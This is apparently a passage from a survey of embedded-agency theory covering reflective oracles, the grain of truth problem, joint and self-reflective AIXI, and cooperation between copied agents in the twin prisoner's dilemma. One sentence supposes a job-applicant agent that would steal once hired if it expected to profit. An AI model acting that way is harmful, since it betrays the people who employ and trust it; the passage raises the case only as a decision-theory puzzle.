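Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. If the opponent predicts that the first player will play heads, it plays tails. But if the first player predicts that, it plays tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both predicting correctly. If they try to predict by running each other's code, each simulation contains another, and neither program halts. A device that determines which ordinary programs halt wouldn't be enough, because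 an opponent with the same device is no longer an ordinary program. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, considered perfect rationality an unattainable ideal in this sense.

Game theorists usually answer this by letting players randomise and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues complain that this makes players a special kind of object that the theorist has to list separately, although in the real world they are no more special than "rocks or clouds". Nash equilibrium also assumes that each player knows how the others behave, without explaining how they could have learned it.

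In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium if each player initially gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is realizability applied to other agents, and it is much harder to satisfy than ordinary realizability.

The grain of truth condition holds, for example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the class of possible strategies contains "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for every $t$, along with the version that never defects first. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian who believes the opponent's strategy is in this class always ends up with a strategy that is also in the class. Two such players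 therefore have a grain of truth about each other.

If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, this is no longer true. A player who is unsure which strategy it faces may do best to defect first and then try to restore cooperation. Tit-for-tat never defects first, and the other strategies never return to cooperating after they defect, so no strategy in the class does both. Adding one that does gives the opponent more possibilities to consider, which may call for another new strategy, and so on. As with AIXI, an ideal Bayesian is usually more complicated than anything it has hypotheses about.

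Demski and Garrabrant point out that in games the assumption can be inconsistent as well as unrealistic. If two deterministic players in matching pennies each learned to predict the other and played the best response, each would win nearly every round, which is impossible because every round has a loser. The grain of truth problem is to avoid this by finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

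### What a reflective oracle is

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Oracles usually form a hierarchy. An oracle that determines which ordinary programs halt can't do the same for programs that use it. That requires a stronger oracle, which in turn can't determine which of the programs that use it halt, and so on. Fallenstein and colleagues defined an oracle that answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle.

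Let $M$ be a program that can flip coins and consult the oracle $O$. A query is a pair $(M,p)$, where $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "does $M$ output 1 with probability above $p$?". The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if, for every query,

$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1\text{ for certain}$$

$$P(M^O=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0\text{ for certain}$$

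where $M^O$ is the output of $M$ when it runs with this oracle. If $M$ always outputs 0 or 1, the lower line just means that the oracle must answer no whenever the probability of a 1 is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, neither line applies and the oracle can give either answer or pick one at random. Separate calls are independent, even when they concern the same query, so one probability per query describes an oracle completely.

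The conditions also allow for programs that may never finish. Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.3 and no for every $p$ above 0.5. For $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5, it may give either answer.

A program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts seems to break the definition. Let $M$ ask the oracle about $(M,\tfrac12)$, that is, whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $\tfrac12$, and then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

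- If $r<\tfrac12$, then $M$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer yes. That would make $r=1$, a contradiction.
- If $r>\tfrac12$, then $M$ outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer no. That would make $r=0$, also a contradiction.
- If $r=\tfrac12$, then $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither condition applies, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

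So every reflective oracle must answer yes to this question 50% of the time. If the query uses $p=0.7$ instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time.

Some questions have several acceptable answers. Suppose $M$ asks the oracle whether $M$ is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, because $M$ then always outputs 1. An oracle that always answers no is also consistent, as is one that answers by tossing a fair coin.

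### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once. This isn't obvious, because programs can query the oracle about each other in arbitrarily complicated ways. In outline, the proof goes as follows.

Any candidate oracle corresponds to two infinite tables. One gives the probability of a yes to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. If we fill them in arbitrarily, they will contradict each other, so we correct them. The corrected entry for the query $(M, p)$ is 1 if $M$'s probability in the program table is above $p$, and 0 if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the entry can be any value from 0 to 1.

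To correct a program's entry, we look one step ahead. If the next step is ordinary computation, the new entry is the old entry for the resulting state. If the next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, the new entry is the average of the old entries for the possible next states, using the query table for the probabilities of the oracle's answers. If the next step is to halt, the new entry is the program's output. Tables that are a valid correction of themselves describe a reflective oracle.

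For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle says, correction turns any $r$ below a half into 1 and any $r$ above a half into 0. At exactly a half, every value is an acceptable correction, so a half is the only value that can correct to itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in an infinite-dimensional version that Ky Fan published in 1952, guarantees a self-correcting pair of tables for all programs together. The theorem requires the acceptable corrections to form a set without gaps, so the oracle has to be able to randomise rather than only answer a definite yes or no.

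The theorem shows that an oracle exists but gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues devised a search that settles on one in the limit. It lists all possible queries. At stage $k$ it has a table of rough answers to the first $k$ queries, each a multiple of $2^{-k}$, and it runs the relevant programs for $k$ steps to check that the table doesn't yet break either condition. Then it extends the table by one query, with finer answers, or backtracks if no extension works. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, and some path goes on forever because a reflective oracle exists, so every answer eventually settles, although, as with other limit-computable quantities, nobody can tell when.

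This also means that reflective oracles can't generally be used to determine which programs halt. If they could, a program could use that knowledge to compute in finite time how the limit-computable oracle answers a question about the program itself. The program could then deterministically do the opposite, so the oracle would have no consistent answer.

### Agents that consult the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that make perfect predictions without simulating anyone. The world is a program $W$ that contains the agent's own program $A$ and perhaps other agents. Another program, $W_A(a)$, describes what would happen if the agent took action $a$. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a utility function $u$ with values between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be a program that outputs 1 with probability

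$$\frac{u(W_A(1))-u(W_A(0))+1}{2}$$

averaged over anything random in the world. This is above a half exactly when action 1 is better. So the agent just asks the oracle about $(E,\tfrac12)$ and does what it says. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the ten, with a utility of 1, and action 0 be taking the five, with a utility of 0.5. Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability $(1-0.5+1)/2=0.75$, and the agent takes the ten.

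In matching pennies, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players play heads, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. The first player wins if the choices match, so heads wins with probability $s_2$ and tails with probability $1-s_2$, and the player's $E$ outputs 1 with probability $s_2$. The second player wins if the choices differ, so its $E$ outputs 1 with probability $1-s_1$.

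If $s_1$ were above a half, the oracle would have to make the opponent always play tails. Then $s_2$ would be 0, and the oracle would have to make the first player always play tails, contradicting the assumption. If $s_1$ were below a half, the opponent would always play heads and so would the first player, another contradiction. Hence $s_1=\tfrac12$, and similar reasoning gives $s_2=\tfrac12$. Both players toss fair coins, although neither program contains an instruction to randomise. Both programs also halt, because each only makes a single call to the oracle.

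This works for any game with finitely many players and actions. The agents' behaviour is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask, and each equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that, for suitable finite sets of questions, we can construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. So finding a Nash equilibrium and finding a reflective oracle are nearly the same task, at least in simple cases.

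But the agent takes the ten only because somebody supplied the right $W_A$. Fallenstein and colleagues assume this program is given, and require in general only that it agree with the real world about the action the agent actually takes. Suppose we supply one in which the five leads to 5 and the ten leads to 0. The agent takes the five and gets 5. This matches $W_A$, so the requirement is met. This is the belief from the spurious proof, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not exclude it.

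The choice of $W_A$ matters just as much when no agent has a silly belief. Fallenstein and colleagues have causal decision theory in mind, where we imagine replacing only the agent's output signal. Such an agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the copy does. If $W_A$ instead changed both copies' outputs together, the agent would cooperate. The oracle works equally well with either version of $W_A$. An agent can use it to find out what other programs do, but we have to settle, before anyone consults it, what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

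### Learning to play against equals

Leike and colleagues apply the oracle to agents like AIXI, which must learn about their environment. The agents' hypothesis class contains every environment computable by a program with access to the oracle. Some of those programs may run forever without producing an output, and the oracle then fills in the missing probability. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle might raise the two probabilities to 0.42 and 0.58. It then answers queries from other programs consistently with those numbers.

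A program with the oracle can then compute the mixture of all these environments, weighted by a prior, and an optimal policy for that mixture. Exact ties between actions, which were one obstacle to computing AIXI, are harmless here because whichever action the oracle picks is optimal. The resulting Bayesian agent therefore belongs to the class of things it has hypotheses about. It can give positive probability to the true environment even when that environment contains other agents as powerful as itself. Leike's PhD thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states the same result and contains the proofs for several agents.

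Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour if the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its strategy, but each has a prior that gives a very high probability to never receiving reward again if it deviates from its routine. As long as the routine brings in some reward, neither will deviate to test this belief. The players therefore never get near an equilibrium, even though both are perfect Bayesians with a grain of truth.

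The remedy is Thompson sampling, an old method in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. This makes it try things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents do this, the probability that each one is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1 for any $\varepsilon>0$. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents don't initially know that other agents exist, and limit-computable policies can achieve it. The agents may still respond badly in situations that never come up, since they have no chance to learn about them.

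Nearly a decade later, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, revisited this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They concluded that the 2016 paper hadn't quite correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it had focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about plain Bayesians who know the rules of the game but not their opponents.

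The missing piece is a single strategy $\zeta$ that players can use as a model of an unknown opponent. It belongs to the class of strategies computable with the oracle, and for every strategy $\pi$ in that class there is a constant $c>0$ such that $\zeta$ gives any sequence of moves at least $c$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. A player who models every opponent as $\zeta$ therefore can't rule out anything the opponents might do. Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that Bayesians in a known, infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that their opponents are also Bayesians, which had seemed necessary in the earlier paper. The new paper also extends the oracle to more than two possible outputs, using a slightly stricter definition.

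These results had looked impossible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in a broad range of repeated games, no class of strategies can satisfy four reasonable-sounding conditions together. Players must learn to predict each other, they must always have a nearly optimal response within the class, and simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, must give another strategy in the class. The fourth condition, purity, requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomised strategy gives more than some minimum probability.

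Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates purity. They list all the programs and define a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle for program $t$'s move and does the opposite. If program $t$ is deterministic, the strategy never matches its move in round $t$. So every deterministic strategy in the class makes at least one move that this strategy would never make in that round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. Rational players only randomise when their options are exactly equal in value, and this is almost never the case after small random changes to the rewards. Players of matching pennies would then stop randomising, and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot accommodate changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can complete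 non-halting programs in a way that makes the values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but it also shows how much the randomisation depends on the oracle.

### How much of the problem this states

The grain of truth problem is one of the few parts of embedded agency with a precise statement and a proved solution. In terms of the previous section's list, the worlds are programs with access to the oracle, under a prior that we may choose fairly freely. The agents are programs of the same kind, and the score is discounted reward. Some admissible agents provably fail, including the two dogmatic players of matching pennies. The only imprecise part of the statement is the requirement that each player's class of strategies be "reasonably large". Without it, we could solve the problem trivially by taking any Nash equilibrium and letting each player's class contain only that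 player's equilibrium strategy. A class that contains every computable strategy is surely large enough.

Reflective oracles are useful mainly because they make agents and their environments the same kind of object. AIXI can't include itself in its hypotheses, but a Bayesian agent with a reflective oracle can include other such agents in its own. Leike and colleagues' agents still have AIXI's separate channels for percepts and actions, though. Their environment can contain a competitor that predicts their moves, but it can't rewrite their programs, so they aren't even space-embedded in Orseau and Ring's sense.

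The agents also have unlimited computing power, which removes much of the problem, as Soares's Heating Up game shows. A reflective agent could crack the box by writing down a program that reverses the hash by brute force, then asking the oracle what each bit of the program's output would be. A 256-bit answer would take 256 questions, so the thermometer would barely move. Demski and Garrabrant object more generally that such agents, like AIXI, know every consequence of their beliefs.

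Fallenstein and colleagues see some value in studying agents that are embedded but otherwise perfect reasoners. Real agents have limited computing power and are also part of the world, so it is hard to tell which of these facts causes which of their difficulties. Studying idealized agents might help to separate them. On the evidence so far, the difficulties do separate, since unlimited computing power plus a reflective oracle solves mutual prediction but not the five-and-ten problem. This counts against the idea that self-reference is a single difficulty, and even more against the idea that embedded agency is one.

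The choice of oracle also matters. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each only wants to choose the same side as the other. Both go left under one reflective oracle, both go right under another, and both toss coins under a third. They will pass safely without communicating if they share either of the first two oracles, but they will crash if one driver uses the first and the other uses the second, even though both oracles are valid.

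Reflective oracles can answer certain questions about non-halting programs in any way, and Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability measure, even an uncomputable one, is computable with some reflective oracle. A full problem statement would therefore have to specify an oracle or explain how agents come to have the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They consider it more sensible for one agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment, as in their version of an agent that predicts its own actions.

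## Universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its actions, which its hypotheses take as inputs. An obvious way to treat the agent as part of the world is to make it predict both. Its history is already a single sequence, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and a hypothesis can assign probabilities to the whole sequence instead of only to the percepts.

Meulemans and colleagues call a hypothesis of this kind a universe. "The light comes on whenever the switch is up" describes only an environment, while "The agent flips the switch at random, and the light comes on whenever the switch is up" describes a universe, because it also describes how the agent acts.

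### From two models to one

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has two separate mixtures of hypotheses, one about its environment, which it updates on percepts, and one about its own policy, which it updates on actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

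Although the agent plans only one step ahead, it learns to predict its own behaviour and so comes to expect that it will keep making these one-step improvements. Improving by one step on an agent that already plans one step amounts to planning two steps, and so on. Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI under some further assumptions, one of which is that its own policy is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues did not prove that this holds for any particular class of policies, but reflective oracles later made it possible to construct a class for which it does.

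Self-AIXI's two mixtures are independent of each other, so it learns nothing about its environment when it takes an action it didn't expect. That would be a mistake if the environment contained a copy of it. Suppose an agent may be running any of four programs, and its partner runs the same one. A joint prior can give a weight of 1/4 to each of the four matching pairs, but independent uniform priors give 1/16 to each of the sixteen pairs. The usual upper bound on a Bayesian predictor's total error is $-\log_2$ of the weight it initially gave to the truth. This bound is 2 bits for the joint prior and 4 bits for the independent ones.

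Meulemans and colleagues call the difference of 2 bits the degree of functional similarity between the agent and its environment. This is only a difference between upper bounds, and they note that the two kinds of prior sometimes make the same predictions. But they show that the joint predictor is never worse on average, when the average is weighted by the joint prior.

### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

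The most direct way to combine the two models is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its beliefs are a mixture

$$\xi(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)$$

where the $\nu_i$ are all the distributions over histories that a program can approximate from below, and the $w_i$ are their prior weights. To predict a percept, joint AIXI conditions on the history and on the action it is considering. It then plans ahead as AIXI does. Researchers had usually assumed that this wouldn't work, and Wyeth and Hutter investigated because they could find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent.

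The trouble is that a hypothesis can now gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts percepts badly. Suppose that every percept simply copies the agent's last action, and that the agent has two equally weighted hypotheses:

- Actions are fair coin flips, and the percept always matches the action.
- Each action is a 1 with probability 90%, and the percept matches the action with probability 80%.

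The agent plays 1 ten times and sees ten matching percepts. Each turn has likelihood 0.5 under the first hypothesis and $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ under the second, so the second ends up about 38 times as likely as the first. After choosing to play 1 on the first turn, but before seeing the percept, the agent was 87% sure of a match. At the same point in the eleventh turn, it is only 80% sure. An agent that updated only on percepts would be 98% sure.

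In this example, we could easily add a third hypothesis that combines the second one's predictions about actions with perfect copying. Joint AIXI's class contains many combinations like this, but perhaps not all the ones it needs. Separating a hypothesis's predictions about actions from its predictions about percepts requires dividing one probability by another. Even if a program can approximate both probabilities from below, it may not be able to approximate their ratio that way.

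Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about Solomonoff induction to show that joint AIXI's beliefs can fail even in this simple environment. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the next percept matching the action keeps dropping below a fixed number less than 1. For some sequence, the probability it gives to the entire run of matching percepts also shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture always gives that run at least some fixed positive probability, because AIXI treats the actions as inputs and has the copying environment among its hypotheses.

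The sequences in these theorems are adversarially chosen to make the predictor fail, and no program can compute them. Joint AIXI's actions may never form such a sequence. In the copying environment Wyeth and Hutter use, the percept is a reward of 0 or 1, so the best policy is to play 1 forever. That sequence is computable, and joint AIXI would learn to predict it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

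Wyeth and Hutter also show that, with normalised beliefs, joint AIXI eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in its class with near certainty, whatever actions it takes, as long as the interaction never ends. Without normalisation, the probabilities that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalisation scales them up to add up to 1, so 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.375 and 0.625. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

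Universal induction doesn't completely fail when an agent treats its actions as things to predict, but we lack a guarantee as strong as AIXI's because joint AIXI isn't in its own hypothesis class.

### Requirements for an embedded universal agent

Meulemans and colleagues turn this gap into a problem statement, which they call Problem G.1. They ask for a class of policies, a class of environments, a class of universes and a universal prior over the universes, such that:

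1. The policies include every computable policy.
2. The environments include every computable environment.
3. The universes include every computable distribution over histories.
4. Any policy in the first class, interacting with any environment in the second, produces a universe in the third.
5. At least one of the policies carries out a form of Bayesian planning that uses the mixture of all the universes.

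The first three requirements are easy to meet, since we can make the classes as large as we like. Combining the last two is difficult because the agent has to be able to consider every universe that results from putting the agent itself into one of the environments.

Joint AIXI can't do this. Its universes are those that a program can approximate from below, but no program can approximate joint AIXI's own behaviour from below. If we leave joint AIXI out of the class of policies, it doesn't meet the fifth requirement. Including it can violate the fourth, because even a computable environment may combine with it to produce a universe outside the class of universes.

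Problem G.2 extends this to any number of agents, each with its own finite sets of actions, observations and rewards. It also requires that when policies from the class fill some of the places in a multi-agent environment, the remaining agents face an environment that is also in the class. For example, fixing the policies of two players in a three-player game must leave the third player with an environment in the class. An agent that meets all of these requirements can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues also want the class of universes to be no larger than necessary, so that it doesn't include anything "too incomputable".

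One way to solve both problems is to let every policy, environment and universe be a program with access to a reflective oracle. The embedded Bayesian planner can then be a program of the same kind. This extends the earlier solution, in which agents like AIXI had hypotheses about one another but not about themselves.

The other solution, the Reflective Universal Inductor, is new. It consists of a single universal predictor $\rho$ and an oracle that answers questions such as "after the string $x$, does $\rho$ assign a probability greater than $p$ to the next bit being 1?". The predictor is a weighted mixture of programs that can query the oracle about the predictor's own probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor satisfying this circular definition exists, which, as with reflective oracles, isn't obvious.

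The two solutions differ in how they treat programs that run forever. A reflective oracle can fill in the missing probability arbitrarily, but the Reflective Universal Inductor leaves it out of the mixture, as Solomonoff induction does. The tradeoff is that all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, and each program can query the oracle only a limited number of times for each bit it outputs. This rules out optimal planning over an infinite future, so the agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though that number can grow over time.

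### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent with hypotheses about itself can treat its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In the version Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

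Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, recommends defecting. If the copy cooperates with probability $s$ whatever the agent does, cooperating yields $2s$ on average and defecting yields $3s+(1-s)=1+2s$.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what we should expect on learning that the agent has taken it. If the agent knows its opponent is a copy, it can infer from its own action that the copy has done the same, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

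An agent may be unsure whether it is facing a copy. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, and let an unrelated opponent cooperate with probability $q$. Then cooperating has expected payoff $2p+2q(1-p)$, defecting has expected payoff $p+(1+2q)(1-p)$, and the difference is $2p-1$. So the evidential agent cooperates if it is more than 50% sure that the other player is a copy, regardless of $q$.

Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach for their agents, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because today's large prediction models also estimate conditional probabilities. They work through a repeated version in which two identical agents don't know that they are identical and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes the other's policy is an independent draw from the same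 prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects for the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}$$

For example, suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each agent's probability that it faces a copy starts at 20% and rises to 33%, 45% and then 56%. The agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth on. But if always-defecting policies make up at least a quarter of the prior, $m_k$ never falls below 0.25, the probability never rises above 50%, and the agents defect forever.

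So the result depends on $\alpha$. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large value, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents. This is a good reason to give the universe with copies more weight than any particular universe with different agents, but there are many universes with different agents, and their weights add up. If it takes $c$ extra bits to specify that the other player is the same, $\alpha$ will be roughly $2^{-c}$, which may not be large.

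If always-defecting policies have a total weight of 1/16, for instance, agents with $c=3$ will eventually cooperate and agents with $c=5$ never will. The value of $c$ depends on which universal machine we use to measure simplicity. This choice can therefore determine how the agents behave forever, whereas Neth's objection to Solomonoff induction was that it affects early predictions.

Cooperation is also not strictly a result of embeddedness. Meulemans and colleagues show that a dualistic agent can cooperate in the same way if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its actions. This agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, but nothing it observes will contradict that belief. They argue that a belief in copied agents is easier to justify than an ad hoc belief in a copying environment. That seems right, but it is a claim about which priors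 are reasonable, and both agents behave the same way.

### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to defecting while the other still cooperated would get 3 instead of 2. Meulemans and colleagues propose a different standard, the embedded equilibrium, which allows that the other player might have switched too.

At an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to a set of conditional expectations. The expectations for actions the agent sometimes takes come from what really happens, and those for actions it never takes come from a distribution, known to all the agents, over possible universes. This distribution represents how the agents' policies are related, perhaps because they share genes or a designer trained them together.

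For the twins, suppose both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, an agent that learns it has defected should conclude that its twin has too. Defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, we get two agents that always cooperate and still have well-defined expectations about what would have happened if they had defected, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If we instead use a distribution that holds the other player's policy fixed, defecting is worth 3 and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a distribution of this kind.

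This distribution plays the same role as $W_A$, the program that Fallenstein and colleagues' agents used to determine what would happen if they acted differently. The definition of an embedded equilibrium lets us state precisely which counterfactuals we are using, but we still have to supply them. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an agent's behaviour with what it might have done instead requires assumptions.

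The learning agents get these expectations from their priors. In an infinitely repeated game where the players know their own payoffs and see one another's moves, embedded agents with a grain of truth end up close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly right about what will happen. If all the agents also start with the same mixture of universes, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium in the full sense.

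### The five and the ten again

An embedded Bayesian agent avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem as long as it gives every finite history some probability. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But this doesn't guarantee sensible expectations about the ten. Suppose an agent that doesn't know what the notes are worth has these three universes, with invented weights and a negligible remainder for everything else:

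| Universe | Prior weight |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the five and gets 5 | 98% |
| The agent takes the ten and gets 0 | 1.5% |
| The agent takes the ten and gets 10 | 0.5% |

Given that it takes the ten, the agent expects $(1.5\times0+0.5\times10)/2=2.5$. It expects 5 from taking the five, so it does that and gets 5. The first universe was the true one, because it correctly describes what the agent does and receives. The agent gave that universe a weight of 98%, so its prior contained much more than a grain of truth. Its beliefs become even more accurate after it acts, but it is still wrong about what it would get by taking the ten.

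Meulemans and colleagues prove a very general version of this. In any environment, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. The same is true of subjective equilibria between dualistic agents, such as the players in the earlier game of matching pennies who wrongly expected to be punished for changing their routine. An agent that knows its own payoffs wouldn't make this mistake about the banknotes. In general, though, agents need to explore, and Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling to agents with hypotheses about themselves.

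### Agents that may not do what they planned

A few months earlier, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) proposed a similar agent that plans differently. His self-reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses only its current action and predicts the rest of its behaviour.

Self-prediction is useful for agents that don't fully control themselves. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions and never predicts them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its history that it misbehaves there, and stay out. Meulemans and colleagues' agent that plans over an infinite future would have the same problem as AIXI, because it ignores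 its predictions about itself when it chooses a policy. Their agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead use those predictions for everything after those steps.

Wyeth thinks this is also a better illustration of embeddedness than Soares's Heating Up game. A practical approximation to AIXI that controlled its own computations could learn from experience that some computations make it hot, but it would have more trouble if the heat changed which actions it took.

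An agent that predicts its own future actions can do worse than one that plans them, as Wyeth illustrates with a puzzle called sink or swim. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It can swim well, but it could also jump in and then choose to drown. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans its whole route jumps in and swims. An agent that plans only its next step and predicts the rest jumps only if it is more than 50% confident that it would then choose to swim. Otherwise, it stays where it is and never learns whether it would have swum.

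The proof that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI relies on a technical assumption that rules out cases like this one. Wyeth says the assumption amounts to assuming the conclusion, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures. They avoid the assumption by having their agents plan further and further ahead over time. But such an agent also assumes that it will control more and more of its future actions, which is what gets the robot into trouble.

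Wyeth tried to prove that an agent behaves almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule. He later added a note saying that the proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

He also found that, with a reflective oracle, a single mixture over universes gives any history the same probability, up to a constant factor, as separate mixtures over policies and environments. This is consistent with the importance that Meulemans and colleagues attach to joint beliefs. A constant factor doesn't affect what an agent eventually learns to predict about the actions it takes, but it can affect whether twins cooperate, because that depends on $\alpha$, which is such a constant.

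### What the problem statement leaves open

Problem G.1 is more explicit than anything Soares gave for naturalized induction, although Meulemans and colleagues label it informal. It specifies fairly well which worlds to consider, and it is non-trivial, since joint AIXI provably fails to meet it. It does less well on the other items in the yardstick for a formal problem statement.

Problem G.1 has no real score. Its agents maximise reward, but the fifth requirement is only for some form of Bayesian planning and sets no standard for how well the agent must do. The agent that takes the five instead of the ten could meet that requirement. Problem G.1 mainly constrains the agent's hypotheses, which have to include the agent, whereas Orseau and Ring's definition mainly constrains the agent's results.

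It is clear what counts as the agent, but only because the setup keeps AIXI's channels. Actions and percepts still alternate, and the agent is whatever produces the actions. Orseau and Ring's agent could lose its boundary or be destroyed, but neither can easily happen here. Meulemans and colleagues say that their requirements aren't meant to cover every aspect of embedded agency, such as the possibility that the agent or the environment might modify the agent's policy.

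The agent chooses one action at a time, taking its history as given. This is enough for the twins but probably not for the job applicant whose interviewer can read its source code, because the agent would steal once hired if it expected to profit. Decision theories that evaluate whole policies are meant to handle such cases, but Meulemans and colleagues set them aside, partly because they are hard to formalise in this setting.

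Finally, these agents have far more computing power than any physical agent could have. Wyeth accepts this as a simplification, but he isn't certain that "how should a computationally unbounded embedded agent act?" is a well-defined question. Any agent inside a world with limited computation must itself be limited. We could give the agent and the world more and more computing power, but the answer might depend on whose grows faster. He also now doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation, since an agent with that much computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.

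## Agents smaller than the world they model

An agent with a reflective oracle is never uncertain about what its own beliefs imply, but a physical agent has no such oracle. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, one of Demski and Garrabrant's original posts, doubted their claim that an agent inside the world can't hold an exact model of it. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as holding a model.

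### What fits in a small head

A complete description of a world can be short. The rule of the Game of Life takes a few lines, and if a short program also generated the starting pattern, a patch of cells could store a full specification of the grid that contains it. The specification wouldn't need a separate entry for the patch, because it already determines everything the patch does.

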